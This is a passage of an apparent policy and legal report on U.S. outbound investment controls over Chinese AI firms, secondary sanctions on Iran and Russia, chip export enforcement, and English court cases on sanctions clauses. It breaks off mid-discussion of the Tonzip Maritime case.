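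When an American investor holds votes in a foreign company through other companies, the U.S. Treasury (2024) counts all the votes held by a company the investor controls, but only a proportionate share of those held by a company it does not control. For example, an American group might have 60 per cent of the votes in a Hong Kong company and 40 per cent in a Singapore company, which hold 40 and 30 per cent, respectively, of the votes in a Tokyo investment firm. The group controls the Hong Kong company, so its full 40 per cent counts. It does not control the Singapore company, so only 40 per cent of that company's 30 per cent counts, or 12 per cent. The total is 52 per cent, so the Tokyo firm is a controlled foreign entity. Under the sanctions method of counting, the Singapore company's votes would not count. The group may not add its share of votes in the Tokyo firm to its share of votes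 on the firm's board.

The test is wider for funds, because the U.S. Treasury (2024) defines "parent" to include a fund's general partner and its investment adviser, whether or not either has put money in. The Cayman fund in the pension-plan example had Singaporean managers, and no American controlled it. If those managers hired a Boston firm as the fund's investment adviser, the fund would become the Boston firm's controlled foreign entity. The Boston firm could not pass the duty up to a company that owned it, because an intermediate parent still counts as a parent.

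Dechert reports that Treasury proposes to keep this treatment of advisers and is considering whether to extend it to certain sub-advisers. A sub-adviser often handles only part of a fund. If Treasury does so, a Boston firm hired to pick the fund's Japanese shares might be held responsible for a Chinese deal it had no part in, so it would need a right to be told about deals outside its own portfolio.

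### "All reasonable steps"

If a controlled foreign entity makes a prohibited deal, the parent's liability depends on what it did to prevent it. Section 850.302 of the U.S. Treasury regulations lists five factors that officials will consider:

1. agreements between the parent and the foreign entity about complying with the rules;
2. the parent's governance or shareholder rights, and whether it used them;
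3. regular training and internal reporting at both companies;
4. documented internal controls that both companies review periodically;
5. a documented process for testing or auditing those controls.

Officials consider all the circumstances, so a parent could lack one of the listed factors and still have done enough. The list counts a contract between two companies in the same group as evidence of good faith. Such a contract is useful because many parents cannot simply give their subsidiaries orders. A parent with 55 per cent of the votes may face local shareholders who can veto the budget or the choice of directors, and a subsidiary's directors usually have a legal duty to act in the subsidiary's own interest. A signed agreement gives those directors a reason to refuse a profitable deal.

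An adviser needs the agreement more than a majority shareholder does, because an adviser that only recommends investments to a foreign general partner has no votes to block one. Its advisory contract could require the general partner to submit every Chinese deal for review, give the adviser a veto over prohibited deals, and let it resign if the general partner goes ahead anyway. An adviser that did not ask for such terms would have trouble showing that it took all reasonable steps.

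The 30-day period for notifying Treasury starts at closing, but many subsidiaries report to their parents only every quarter. If a Hong Kong subsidiary buys shares on 2 January and first reports the purchase at the end of March, the notice is already two months late. The agreement should therefore require the subsidiary to report a deal before signing it. National Law Review recommends that subsidiaries tell their parents about proposed as well as completed deals.

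Mondaq warns that U.S. companies can face penalties even for subsidiaries' investments that they neither authorised nor knew about. According to Dechert, the proposed rules would clarify that the foreign entity's own knowledge is relevant to the duty to notify. A parent could then gain little by staying uninformed if its subsidiary's manager knew what the target was building. Parents of Chinese subsidiaries face a further difficulty because Chinese law may penalise a company for carrying out foreign restrictions.

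### Americans who direct a foreign fund's deals

A foreign fund with no American parent may still have American managers, who remain U.S. persons wherever they live. Section 850.303 prohibits them from "knowingly directing" a purchase by the fund if they know the rules would prohibit a U.S. person from making it.

The ban applies to people with the authority to make the fund's decisions or take a substantial part in them, alone or in a group. Officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities have that authority. A junior American analyst who builds a spreadsheet usually does not. People with the authority violate the ban only if they use it to direct, order, decide upon or approve the deal.

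An American with that authority can avoid liability through recusal, which means staying out of three kinds of activity:

- the formal decision, including any recommendation;
- the transaction documents, including reviewing, commenting on or signing them;
- negotiations with the target or another party to the deal.

Leaving the room for the vote is therefore not enough if the American wrote the memo that persuaded everyone else. The fund's own quorum rules may also prevent it from approving a deal. A five-member investment committee that needs three members present cannot decide once its three American members recuse themselves. The partnership agreement can fix this by setting a lower quorum for such deals, and the minutes should record who took no part.

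Recusal is a fairly mild restriction. Taking a share of the fund's profits is not among the three activities it covers, so an American partner can step aside while foreign colleagues buy the shares and may still benefit if the shares do well. Recusal does keep the partner's judgement and contacts out of the transaction. Treasury is largely concerned with that kind of help, so the rule makes some sense, though it depends on colleagues not asking the partner for advice informally.

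Recusal also doesn't relieve a parent of its duty. If the Boston firm advises the Cayman fund, its American employees can recuse themselves to avoid directing a prohibited deal, but the firm must still take all reasonable steps to stop it.

The planned extension of this rule to notifiable deals comes from the COINS Act, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). It may matter little for AI, because Treasury's proposal would leave no notifiable AI investments. In other sectors, such as semiconductors, an American on a foreign fund's investment committee might have to report a notifiable purchase but would not have to block it.

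### Amidi and the size of a penalty

Amidi, the American company that paid Treasury's first outbound investment penalty, was liable as the parent of a Chinese fund. It is also the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups and runs programmes for them. The Chinese fund bought a $92,478 stake in Noematrix on 19 April 2025, so a notice would ordinarily have been due by 19 May. On 7 October 2026, Treasury announced a $200,000 fine for not filing one (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026).

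The announcement does not suggest that the investment itself was illegal. Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) infers that it was notifiable because Noematrix develops AI intended to control robots. Amidi could have kept the stake and avoided the penalty by notifying Treasury.

Twice the value of Amidi's deal was only $184,956, so its maximum penalty was the fixed sum of $377,700. The U.S. Treasury set that figure in its *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties*, which adjusted the original sum for inflation. The notice covered the period to 14 January 2026, but law firms were still using the figure in October. Amidi paid more than twice the value of the deal, and Treasury could demand that much only because of the fixed sum.

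The fixed sum is the maximum penalty for any deal below $188,850, so it weighs most heavily on investors with many small stakes. An accelerator that failed to report ten $50,000 purchases could owe up to $3.78 million, while a venture firm that failed to report a single $500,000 purchase could owe up to $1 million. Wilful violations are also crimes, punishable under U.S. Treasury regulations by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

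A parent that finds a missed filing can reduce its penalty by disclosing it, but the disclosure earns no credit if a third party has already told the government. A disclosure by an employee without senior management's authority, such as a whistleblower, generally doesn't count either. Treasury found the Noematrix deal through its own monitoring. Amidi could have disclosed the deal first only if its own fund had told it about the deal, and whether the fund did is not public.

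Under the proposed rules, the purchase would have been prohibited, not just subject to notice, because Noematrix develops AI. Amidi would have had to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

### GVA Capital and the chain behind an investor

Sanctions law raises the reverse problem, in which an American manager holds money belonging to a restricted person abroad. GVA Capital, the San Francisco firm that OFAC fined $216 million, was registered in the Cayman Islands and invested in areas such as AI and robotics. Its managers obtained the $20 million from Suleiman Kerimov by visiting him at his estate in France in 2016. The money went into an American company that OFAC (2025) does not name.

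Kerimov's name wasn't on any of the paperwork for the shares. By 2018 he had an interest in Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust. The trust owned Definition Services in the British Virgin Islands, which owned Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership. Prosperity had put the $20 million into GVA Auto, a Delaware company that GVA had set up to hold the investment. An official who looked up GVA Auto's investors would have found the Guernsey partnership.

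OFAC put Kerimov on the SDN List on 6 April 2018, and GVA's lawyers gave the firm a mistaken opinion within six weeks. They had looked at who nominally owned Prosperity and missed the interest Kerimov kept through the trust, but they did warn GVA to keep him out of any sale or transfer of the shares.

GVA then did, or tried to do, four things that OFAC treated as violations. It consulted Kerimov's nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, on both attempted sales.

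| Date | What GVA did | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Signed an agreement moving Prosperity's stake to Definition | $18.5 million |
| June 2019 | Tried to sell the stake | $20 million |
| August 2020 | Tried to sell it with two other investments | $50 million |
| April and May 2021 | Tried to distribute the company's shares to investors | $18.5 million |

The four dealings add up to $107 million, and OFAC imposed twice that, $214 million, for the sanctions violations. The remaining $1,988,868 of the penalty was for answering a subpoena 28 months late, at $71,031 a month. Only the first dealing went through, so $177 million of the penalty was for transactions that were never completed.

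Paul Weiss thinks the case may mean that OFAC is more willing to act on evidence that a listed person controls an investment or works through a proxy. Investment firms have long relied on OFAC's guidance that its 50 per cent rule covers ownership, not control. The facts were unusually clear, because GVA's managers had met Kerimov and later said in a court filing that he had "installed" his nephew. A case against a fund that knew only the Guernsey partnership's name would be harder to make.

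A representation at the start would not have helped GVA, because Kerimov was not on OFAC's list in September 2016 and Prosperity could have truthfully stated that no sanctioned person had an interest in it. A fund also needs a covenant requiring the investor to report any change in who benefits from its money, and must recheck the beneficiaries' names whenever OFAC updates the list.

Many fund agreements let the manager expel a troublesome investor and pay out its share. If the investor is on the SDN List, the payout is itself a prohibited dealing. In that case, the agreement should instead let the manager freeze the investor's interest, withhold distributions and report the property to OFAC without breaching its duties to the investor.

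### Manus and companies that move abroad

Companies can relocate as easily as funds can. Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports, launched in March 2025. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Treasury's inquiry into the start-up's $75 million funding round, led by Benchmark, became public that May in Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

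Benchmark had taken legal advice before investing, and commentators expected it to argue that it had no duty to notify. Mondaq's *Treasury's Latest Moves* identifies two questions that the case depended on.

One question was whether Manus was Chinese. Its parent company was in the Cayman Islands, it had staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers. But a company still counts as Chinese if its managers run it from Beijing, or if Chinese citizens without U.S. residence hold at least half of its votes, even after it moves abroad.

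The other question was whether Manus developed AI or only built a product on other companies' models. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reports that Manus does not train its own base models from scratch. If Manus's own training used fewer than 10^23 operations, and its agent was not meant for any of the listed uses, Benchmark had a reasonable argument that the current rules did not cover the deal.

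Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark, and its proposal would weaken both arguments. Dechert explains that extending a model's capabilities through an "agentic harness", the software that lets a model act on a user's behalf, could count as development. Manus sells almost exactly this kind of software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the wider tests for Chinese connections to require a more costly inquiry into companies incorporated outside China. Investors would need to ask where the engineers work and who gives them instructions, and to get a covenant requiring the company to report any change.

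Manus moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, after Benchmark had invested, and laid off staff in China. The move could not change the status of Benchmark's investment, which had already closed, and China still had power over the company. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for $2 billion. China blocked the purchase the following spring because it was concerned about losing valuable technology to a rival.

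Meta had already closed the deal and built Manus's technology into its own systems, and Benchmark and other investors had received their money, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove the transferred data and technology. The founders and three existing backers (Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund) bought the shares back from Meta at the same $2 billion valuation. Regulators refused to let new investors join the buyback because they wanted the company returned to its original state, according to The Business Times. Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) says that Manus had raised more than $500 million at a reported $4 billion valuation by October 2026.

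Benchmark kept a return of several times its investment in Manus. This was a poor result for Washington, because Manus had already benefited from a prominent American backer and Tencent, a large Chinese company, now owns Benchmark's former stake. The American rules played no visible part in the outcome.

A termination clause could not help Meta, because it had already completed the purchase. A buyer of a similar company might now keep part of the price in escrow with a third party until the risk of a Chinese order has passed. It could also require the sellers to return the price if a government reverses the deal. Venture funds will resist the repayment term, since they normally pay sale proceeds out to their own investors quickly.

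### Venture firms that split off their Chinese funds

Some American firms have ended these duties by giving up their Chinese business. Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023 that its Chinese arm would become an independent firm, now called HSG, and GGV Capital announced a few months later that it would split its American and Asian businesses. According to Torres Trade Law, HSG's departure came amid scrutiny from the congressional committee on China. Both announcements came before the outbound rules took effect, so the rules cannot have been the only reason.

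An American firm that splits from its Chinese fund stops being the parent only if it no longer acts as the fund's general partner or investment adviser and does not hold most of the votes. A new name is not enough. An agreement to share research would need care, because paid advice on particular investments could make the American firm an adviser again. If the two shared an investment committee, its American members would still direct the Chinese fund's deals.

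After separation, the Chinese firm can still invest. HSG, for example, was one of the backers that bought Manus back from Meta. Americans who still have money in the Chinese firm's funds need binding assurances of their own, and American partners who stay at the firm still have to recuse themselves from prohibited deals.

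## Secondary sanctions: how they work and their record

The outbound investment rules stop applying to a Chinese venture fund once no American owns, manages or advises it, and they never applied to a Singapore bank that lends to the start-ups the fund backs. Washington has no general power to forbid the bank's loans, but it can threaten the bank with the loss of its American business. This kind of threat is a secondary sanction. The United States has used secondary sanctions mainly against trade with Iran and Russia, so most of the evidence about them comes from banks and oil refineries.

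### The choice a foreign bank faces

A bank in Istanbul that sends dollars needs an account at a bank in the United States, called a correspondent account. Kenyon's *Secondary Sanctions* explains that Washington cannot tell foreigners what to do at home in their own currency, but it can forbid Americans to deal with them. If the Istanbul bank has a Russian customer on the US sanctions list, it may have to give up either that customer or its American account.

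Primary sanctions cover payments that pass through New York. Secondary sanctions extend to other payments, such as one in yuan between Turkey and China. Under eCFR's *Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations*, a foreign bank can lose its account at an American bank over dealings "in any location or currency". If Treasury finds that a foreign bank has knowingly provided significant services to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, for example, it must ban the account or attach strict conditions to it. The conditions can include a cap on payments, a ban on trade finance, or a requirement that the American bank approve each payment in advance.

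How a bank responds depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose Russian customers earn the Istanbul bank $2 million a year, and business that needs dollars earns it $200 million. It should drop its Russian customers if it thinks the yearly chance of losing its American account is above 1 per cent. A small bank that earns $3 million from Russian customers and $500,000 from dollar business would keep those customers even if it were certain to lose the account.

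Neither bank in this example owes the United States a legal duty. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions* (2024) makes the same point about the December 2023 order on banks that finance Russia's war industry. The order does not require foreign banks to run a compliance programme, but Treasury may sanction those that handle payments the order covers.

### How the threat becomes a contract clause

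Banks pass this risk on to their customers by contract. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company wants to borrow $400 million from Japanese, Singaporean and German banks to buy AI servers. No American is involved, but the loan is in dollars, and each bank wants to be able to sell its share to an American bank later. The loan agreement might say:

> (*Representation*) Neither the Borrower nor any company it controls is on the SDN List or at least half owned by parties on it. (*Covenant*) The Borrower will not use the loan for business with any such party or repay it with money from such business. It will do nothing that could expose a Lender to U.S. sanctions, whether or not U.S. law applies to the Borrower. (*Flow-down*) The Borrower will obtain the same promises from its tenants. (*Remedy*) If the Borrower breaks this clause, any Lender may cancel its share of the loan and demand repayment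 within ten days.

Under this clause, the company can be in default without having broken any law. Treasury might never have noticed it, but the banks can still demand $400 million. (EU law limits how far European lenders can rely on such terms.)

Insurance contracts often release the insurer from paying a claim if the payment would expose it to sanctions, so a data centre with a listed tenant could find after a fire that it has no cover. Supply contracts commonly let the seller stop deliveries for the same reason. FREE Policy Briefs describes the combined effect on the Russian oil companies Lukoil and Rosneft, as suppliers, banks, insurers and shippers all have to consider their own exposure and fewer are willing to do business with them.

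OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (April 2026) suggested that banks collect the contracts behind payments involving China's small independent refineries, known as teapots, and tell their correspondent banks in China what they expect.

A supplier's promise does not protect the company that relies on it. When Treasury put the refiner Hengli on the SDN List that month, Hengli denied ever trading with Iran and said all its suppliers had guaranteed that their crude did not come from places under U.S. sanctions, according to RFE/RL's *Beijing Pushes Back As US Sanctions Chinese Oil Refinery Over Iran Links*. Treasury says ships already under sanctions had been delivering Iranian oil to Hengli since at least 2023. If so, Hengli could have checked the ships' names against a public list. OFAC also warns that traders forge papers to relabel Iranian oil, most commonly as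 "Malaysian blend".

### Iran: a few banks and five refineries

Treasury has rarely used its power to cut foreign banks off from accounts at US banks. In July 2012 it did this to two banks for dealing with Iranian ones. Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq reduced those dealings and regained its access the next year. Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank controlled by the state oil company CNPC, did little business in dollars and went on handling payments for Iranian oil for years.

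The threat had more effect on companies with a lot of business in the West. South Korea's trade with Iran fell from $17.4 billion in 2011 to about $150 million, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026), and most Korean companies and banks have left Iran. United Nations sanctions also restricted trade with Iran for part of the period.

Since March 2025 Treasury has added five independent Chinese refineries to the SDN List for buying Iranian oil. The best known is Hengli's, which has a capacity of about 400,000 barrels a day. Treasury has also listed ports and ships. Its *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran’s Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet* counts more than 1,000 Iran-related people, companies, vessels and aircraft listed between February 2025 and April 2026. One listed terminal, at Rizhao, is half owned by a unit of the state refiner Sinopec and handles about a fifth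 of Sinopec's crude imports, according to Kennedy's *China vows to protect its firms amid fresh US oil sanctions barrage*. The ownership rule does not extend the restrictions to Sinopec as an owner, but Sinopec has to find another port or risk a penalty itself.

The listings have caused the smaller refineries some trouble. Baird Maritime's *US sanctions Chinese "teapot" refinery*, a Reuters report, describes them struggling to receive crude and selling fuel under other names. Larger independent refiners became more reluctant to buy from Iran. But teapots, much like Bank of Kunlun, have little exposure to American finance, and in April 2026, after a year of listings, OFAC still put China's share of Iran's oil exports at around 90 per cent.

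Iran's exports have since stopped, but the American naval blockade, in place since April 2026, is a more obvious reason than sanctions. In November, the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* reported that no Iranian oil was at sea outside the blockade.

Washington has avoided sanctioning China's largest banks. In April 2026 Treasury sent warning letters to financial institutions in China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Oman, according to WTOP News' *US imposes sanctions on a China-based oil refinery and 40 shippers* (2026). In August it announced a wider campaign, but it had still not penalised any major Chinese bank or business with links to American finance, according to Tang and Amiri's *The U.S. declared an ‘onslaught’ on Iran. China’s banks got a pass* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would not say when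 China and Iran's other main trading partners might face sanctions. WXXI News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent unveils new U.S. economic sanctions to isolate Iran* (2026) quotes him as asking, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" A few days later Treasury proposed cutting off a much smaller target, the Emirati branches of Egypt's Banque Misr.

### Russia: one American bank listing and a large reaction

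Sanctions that bind only a country's own companies often reroute trade instead of stopping it. Moneyness (2024), a blog about money and banking, describes secondary sanctions as an attempt to prevent this. The December 2023 order applied that approach to banks. It was also stricter than the Iran rules in that Treasury could penalise a bank that had not known what a payment was for, as ThePrint reported.

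Treasury widened the order in June 2024 to cover many more Russian customers, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that only one bank, Keremet in Kyrgyzstan, had been sanctioned as a result. Many more banks cut back their Russian business. Turkish exports to Russia were 39 per cent lower in January 2024 than a year earlier, and Turkish banks had stopped opening accounts for Russians. According to *Putin goes to China; US sanctions affect Chinese and Russian bilateral trade* (2024), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, China's three largest state-owned lenders in this business refused payments from sanctioned Russian companies. Chinese banks also began to demand extensive documents from buyers and sellers, which delayed payments. Bank of China cut its net assets in Russia by about 40 per cent from April 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *US financial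 sanctions on Russia are working, but yet to affect trade*.

Trade changed less than banking. China's exports to Russia fell by 3 per cent in the first four months of 2024, and BOFIT attributes part of the fall to weaker car sales after a boom. Small banks with no other foreign business took over many of the payments. GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* describes a recovery in the second half of the year, and total trade between the two countries reached a record $254 billion for 2024.

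Much of the sanctions' effect came through higher prices. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) summarises another BOFIT study, which found that prices of Chinese export-controlled goods rose 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere. Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13 per cent fewer. These changes began well before the December 2023 order, so they reflect the whole set of sanctions on Russia.

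Studies disagree about how much Russia's imports of restricted goods fell overall. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) used Russian customs records and found that imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that banned their export fell by 55 per cent. Russia replaced part of the loss through third countries, so its total imports of those products fell by 27 per cent through 2023. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia's imports of sensitive items largely recovered within a year. Both results could be right if, as seems likely, Russia worked hardest to replace the goods its army needed most.

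CSIS also examined what happened after the United States listed intermediaries. Of the more than 6,000 US listings under the main Russia order, 17 per cent named people or companies outside Russia. That share rose from about 5 per cent in 2022 to about a third in 2025. Turkish exports of sensitive items fell in 2023 and 2024, but exports from India and then other countries rose, and these changes coincided only loosely with particular listings. Funke and Wende (2025) are more optimistic. In their simulation of three trading economies, targeted secondary sanctions reduce Russia's imports of critical technology, though the result depends on how the model represents evasion.

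The clearest success may be the EU's sanctions on two regional Chinese banks that dealt with Russia. The banks stopped all settlements with Russia, and the EU lifted the sanctions in 2026. CEPA adds that a threat can lose its effect if officials don't carry it out, because banks gradually take more risks.

### When companies drop lawful business

A bank that cannot easily tell a lawful payment from a forbidden one may refuse both, which lawyers and economists call over-compliance. If a payment earns a bank $200 in fees and the checks cost $500, refusing it is cheaper even if it is almost certainly lawful. The December 2023 order gave banks another reason to refuse because it had no knowledge test, so a bank could be sanctioned for an honest mistake.

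Turkey's trade figures fit this explanation. Electronics exports, the kind of trade the order was meant to stop, fell by 48.8 per cent in the year to January 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*. Exports of fresh fruit and vegetables fell by 20.4 per cent, though harvests and prices could account for some of that.

The most careful measurement, *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), covers exporters instead of banks. It looks at goods that one sanctioning country had banned and another had not. If the EU had banned sales of a machine part but Japan had not, a Japanese maker could still lawfully ship it, but might expect Japan to follow. The paper compares shipments of such goods with shipments of other products from the same country and of the same product from other countries, to remove the effects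 of national boycotts and changes in demand. Shipments of the lawful goods also fell. Russia lost almost $36 billion of imports in 2022 and 2023 from sanctions imposed after April 2022, and two-thirds of the loss came from goods that the exporter's own country had not banned by the end of 2023.

This is strong evidence that companies respond to the threat of a ban as well as to the ban itself. But it covers companies in the sanctioning countries, whose own governments could penalise them, so a trader in Dubai might react less. The data also end just as the December 2023 order began.

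Exemptions do not fully solve the problem. The Iran bank rules exempt sales of food and medicine, but *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) cites research showing that exemptions can fail because companies go beyond what the law requires. It also cites research showing that companies often keep their restrictions after governments lift the sanctions.

Over-compliance makes sanctions stronger at little cost to the government, but it also harms customers officials never meant to restrict. The same could easily happen with AI. The Malaysian data centre in the loan example could lawfully rent 100 H200 chips to a Chinese online shop, because that is far below the limit of about 758 chips. But its lenders could treat a mistake about the shop's owners as a default on the whole $400 million loan, so the data centre would have good reason to refuse every Chinese tenant.

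### What exists for AI and chips

The Commerce Department's Entity List is the nearest equivalent to secondary sanctions for chips. Losing access to controlled goods may be worse for a chip distributor or a cloud company such as Megaspeed than losing a dollar account, since it can bank elsewhere but has few other places to buy advanced chips.

Export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the country, so adding a foreign trader to the Entity List for reselling one unlawfully is ordinary enforcement. Listing a company that has broken no rule works much like a secondary sanction.

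The experience with Russia suggests what to expect from listing intermediaries. CEPA reports that companies shipping banned goods onwards make up most of the third-country names on American and European lists. Many are shell companies in Hong Kong, where an owner can quickly close one and open another. In the summer of 2024 Commerce began listing whole addresses, so that a new company at a listed address would still be restricted. CEPA judges that this disrupts the trade and makes it more expensive but does not stop it. A chip seller can easily check each installation and delivery address in an end-use statement against the listed addresses.

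The rules on foreign-made chips have had a larger effect on a single company, Huawei. In May 2020 Commerce restricted chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that relied on American equipment and had many American customers, stopped supplying Huawei that September. Later evasion depended on hiding who the chips were for. In 2024 TSMC told American officials that a chip it had made for another customer had turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

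Secondary sanctions in the strict sense now cover some chip sales to Iran. Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026) explains that in August 2026 Treasury added Iran's technology sector to the sectors its sanctions cover. A distributor in any country now risks being added to a US sanctions list if it knowingly makes a significant sale of technology goods to that sector, even if no American takes part.

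The COINS Act adds a sanctions power over investment in Chinese AI companies. The government may forbid all U.S. persons to buy significant amounts of a covered foreign person's shares or debt, according to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*. The existing ban on Americans trading in companies on a Treasury list of Chinese military companies covers only public securities. The new power is broader and could also override the outbound rules' exemption for publicly traded shares. The President must report to Congress by 18 December 2026 on whether any company on the military list is a covered foreign person.

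This power mostly binds Americans, so it isn't a secondary sanction. A fund in Abu Dhabi could still buy the same shares. The Act penalizes anyone who causes a violation, which might include a foreign fund that used a New York broker without saying whose shares it was buying. Extending the restriction further would take a contract, such as a loan agreement in which an American bank makes the Abu Dhabi fund promise not to invest in the listed company.

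### Whether the banking record carries over to chips

The following comparison is a rough one, but it shows why the same threat can work on one company and fail on another.

| Company | What the United States can withhold | How much the company needs it | Who can take over its trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank | Dollar accounts | Every day | Small banks with little dollar business |
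| Chinese teapot refinery | Dollar accounts, American goods | Little | Other refineries |
| Chip foundry | Equipment, software, American customers | Constantly | Very few companies |
| Established server maker or cloud company | New chips | For each new generation | Competitors, if they can get chips |
| Shell company that resells chips | The next delivery | Only until it has the chips | Another shell company |

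Secondary sanctions may work better for chips than for banking and oil because no small foundry can take over from TSMC. There are many banks and refineries, and a small one can take on business that a large one gives up. Large server makers and cloud companies also have a lot to lose, because they will need next year's chips as well as this year's.

Secondary sanctions are less promising against chip distributors. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of companies in neutral countries during the Russia sanctions, found that those selling more to the sanctioning countries complied more. Those that bought more of their inputs there tended to reroute banned goods to Russia. A chip distributor is closer to the second group, because it buys from American companies and may have customers anywhere. Sanctions could cut off its supply of chips, but that supply also allows it to smuggle them.

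Chips are also much easier to move than oil. At the Earthmade price, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in the Super Micro case would be about 1,800 machines. At roughly 130 kilograms each, they would weigh about 240 tonnes, and two or three cargo aircraft could carry them. At $70 a barrel, the same money would buy 7.3 million barrels of oil, enough to fill nearly four supertankers. Officials can track tankers by satellite and add them to a sanctions list, but servers travel among ordinary air freight. Ordinary electronics have already moved this way. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *$23.7 Billion in Western companies’ goods reaching Russia via China* found that Western companies' subsidiaries outside the sanctioning countries made 61 per cent of the Western content in China's exports to Russia.

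China's size is the greater obstacle. When the large Chinese banks began to refuse Russian payments, Russia bought about 3 per cent of China's exports, so the banks gave up little to protect their access to dollars. A bank in Singapore or Seoul would lose far more by refusing Chinese customers in general. Threats would therefore have to cover only dealings with particular laboratories or distributors, and other Chinese companies could then buy on their behalf.

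Retaliation would also hurt the United States more. According to Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*, sanctions on major Chinese banks would leave many American companies unable to pay Chinese factories. Reed Smith reports that China has already ordered its companies not to comply with the sanctions on the five refineries. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, so foreign distributors may reasonably expect it to hold back again when relations with Beijing matter more than enforcement.

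Frequent threats also encourage companies to find alternatives. CSIS notes that China's own cross-border payment system now handles more than $100 billion a day, although Europe's attempt to trade with Iran outside the dollar completed only a handful of transactions before closing in 2023. A foreign data centre that fears losing its American chips could start buying Chinese ones. Chinese chips are less capable for now, so the threat is probably strongest while that gap lasts.

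Secondary pressure on chip intermediaries may have its greatest effect by raising prices. If smugglers and their bankers charged Chinese AI developers a premium like the one Russia paid, chips would cost about 72 per cent more. A developer with a fixed budget would then get 42 per cent fewer chips, even if officials never intercepted a shipment.

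## Contract disputes over sanctions clauses and the EU blocking statute

A company that drops a customer because of a foreign restriction may be breaking its contract, and the customer can sue. A judge then has to decide whether the contract allowed the company to drop the customer and, in some European cases, whether doing so was illegal.

Suppose a London company agrees to sell 100 AI servers, from stock it holds near Seoul, to a joint venture owned equally by a Korean company and a Chinese company on the Entity List. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, the delivery will need a U.S. licence. The seller refuses to deliver. The joint venture pays $3 million more for servers elsewhere and sues in London for the difference.

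Because the parties chose English law, the court does not apply American export law directly but asks whether the contract excuses the seller. If the contract doesn't address this, the seller has a narrow defence, which is that English courts generally won't enforce an obligation that is unlawful where it must be performed. Société Générale relied on this rule successfully in a 2025 case brought by companies in the EuroChem fertiliser group. It may not help the London seller, because the servers would change hands in South Korea, where American export law is not local law. The seller might then have to pay damages or break the U.S. rules. Clifford Chance's *Sanctions Clauses* (2026) adds that a party without a clause has to prove that performance would actually contravene sanctions, not just that there is a real risk it would.

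### Whether a risk of sanctions is enough

The High Court case *Mamancochet Mining Ltd v Aegis Managing Agency Ltd & Ors* (2018) arose after thieves used false documents in 2012 to take two cargoes of steel, worth about $3.8 million, from a warehouse in Iran. The insurers accepted that the claim was valid in principle but refused to pay it. Their policy released them "to the extent that" payment "would expose" them to any sanction, prohibition or restriction under United Nations, EU, British or American rules. Nine of the eleven insurers still in the case were British companies with American owners, so the U.S. rules on Iran covered them.

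The insurers argued that they were "exposed" if there was a risk that OFAC would penalise them, even wrongly. Mr Justice Teare disagreed, holding that they had to show the law prohibited the payment. He reasoned that a policyholder would not readily agree to lose a valid claim because an official might make a mistake. If the parties had meant that, he would have expected clearer words, such as "exposure to the risk of being sanctioned".

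The judge therefore had to decide what American law allowed. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, so he heard from an American lawyer for each side. He concluded that a temporary exemption allowed payment until 4 November 2018, which gave the insurers 23 days from the judgment to pay.

The insurers also argued that an earlier ban had permanently ended their liability. U.S. rules had prohibited payment from March 2013 and allowed it again, in sterling, from January 2016. The judge held that the words "to the extent that" only suspended the duty to pay while a ban lasted. If the London company's contract had used the same wording when the Affiliates Rule first applied, its duty to deliver would have paused in September 2025 and resumed six weeks later.

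A differently worded clause gave a shipowner much more freedom in the Court of Appeal's *Tonzip Maritime (Singapore) PTE Ltd v 2 Rivers PTE Ltd* (2026). In November 2021 the owner refused to load Russian oil onto its tanker. The oil's shipper, Neftisa, had belonged to Mikhail Gutseriev, a businessman whom the EU and the United Kingdom had sanctioned that summer. He had transferred his interest to his brother. The contract allowed the owner to refuse any voyage that, in its "reasonable judgement", sanctions prohibited or that would "expose" it to sanctions. The clause's next sentence called these possibilities "such risk".

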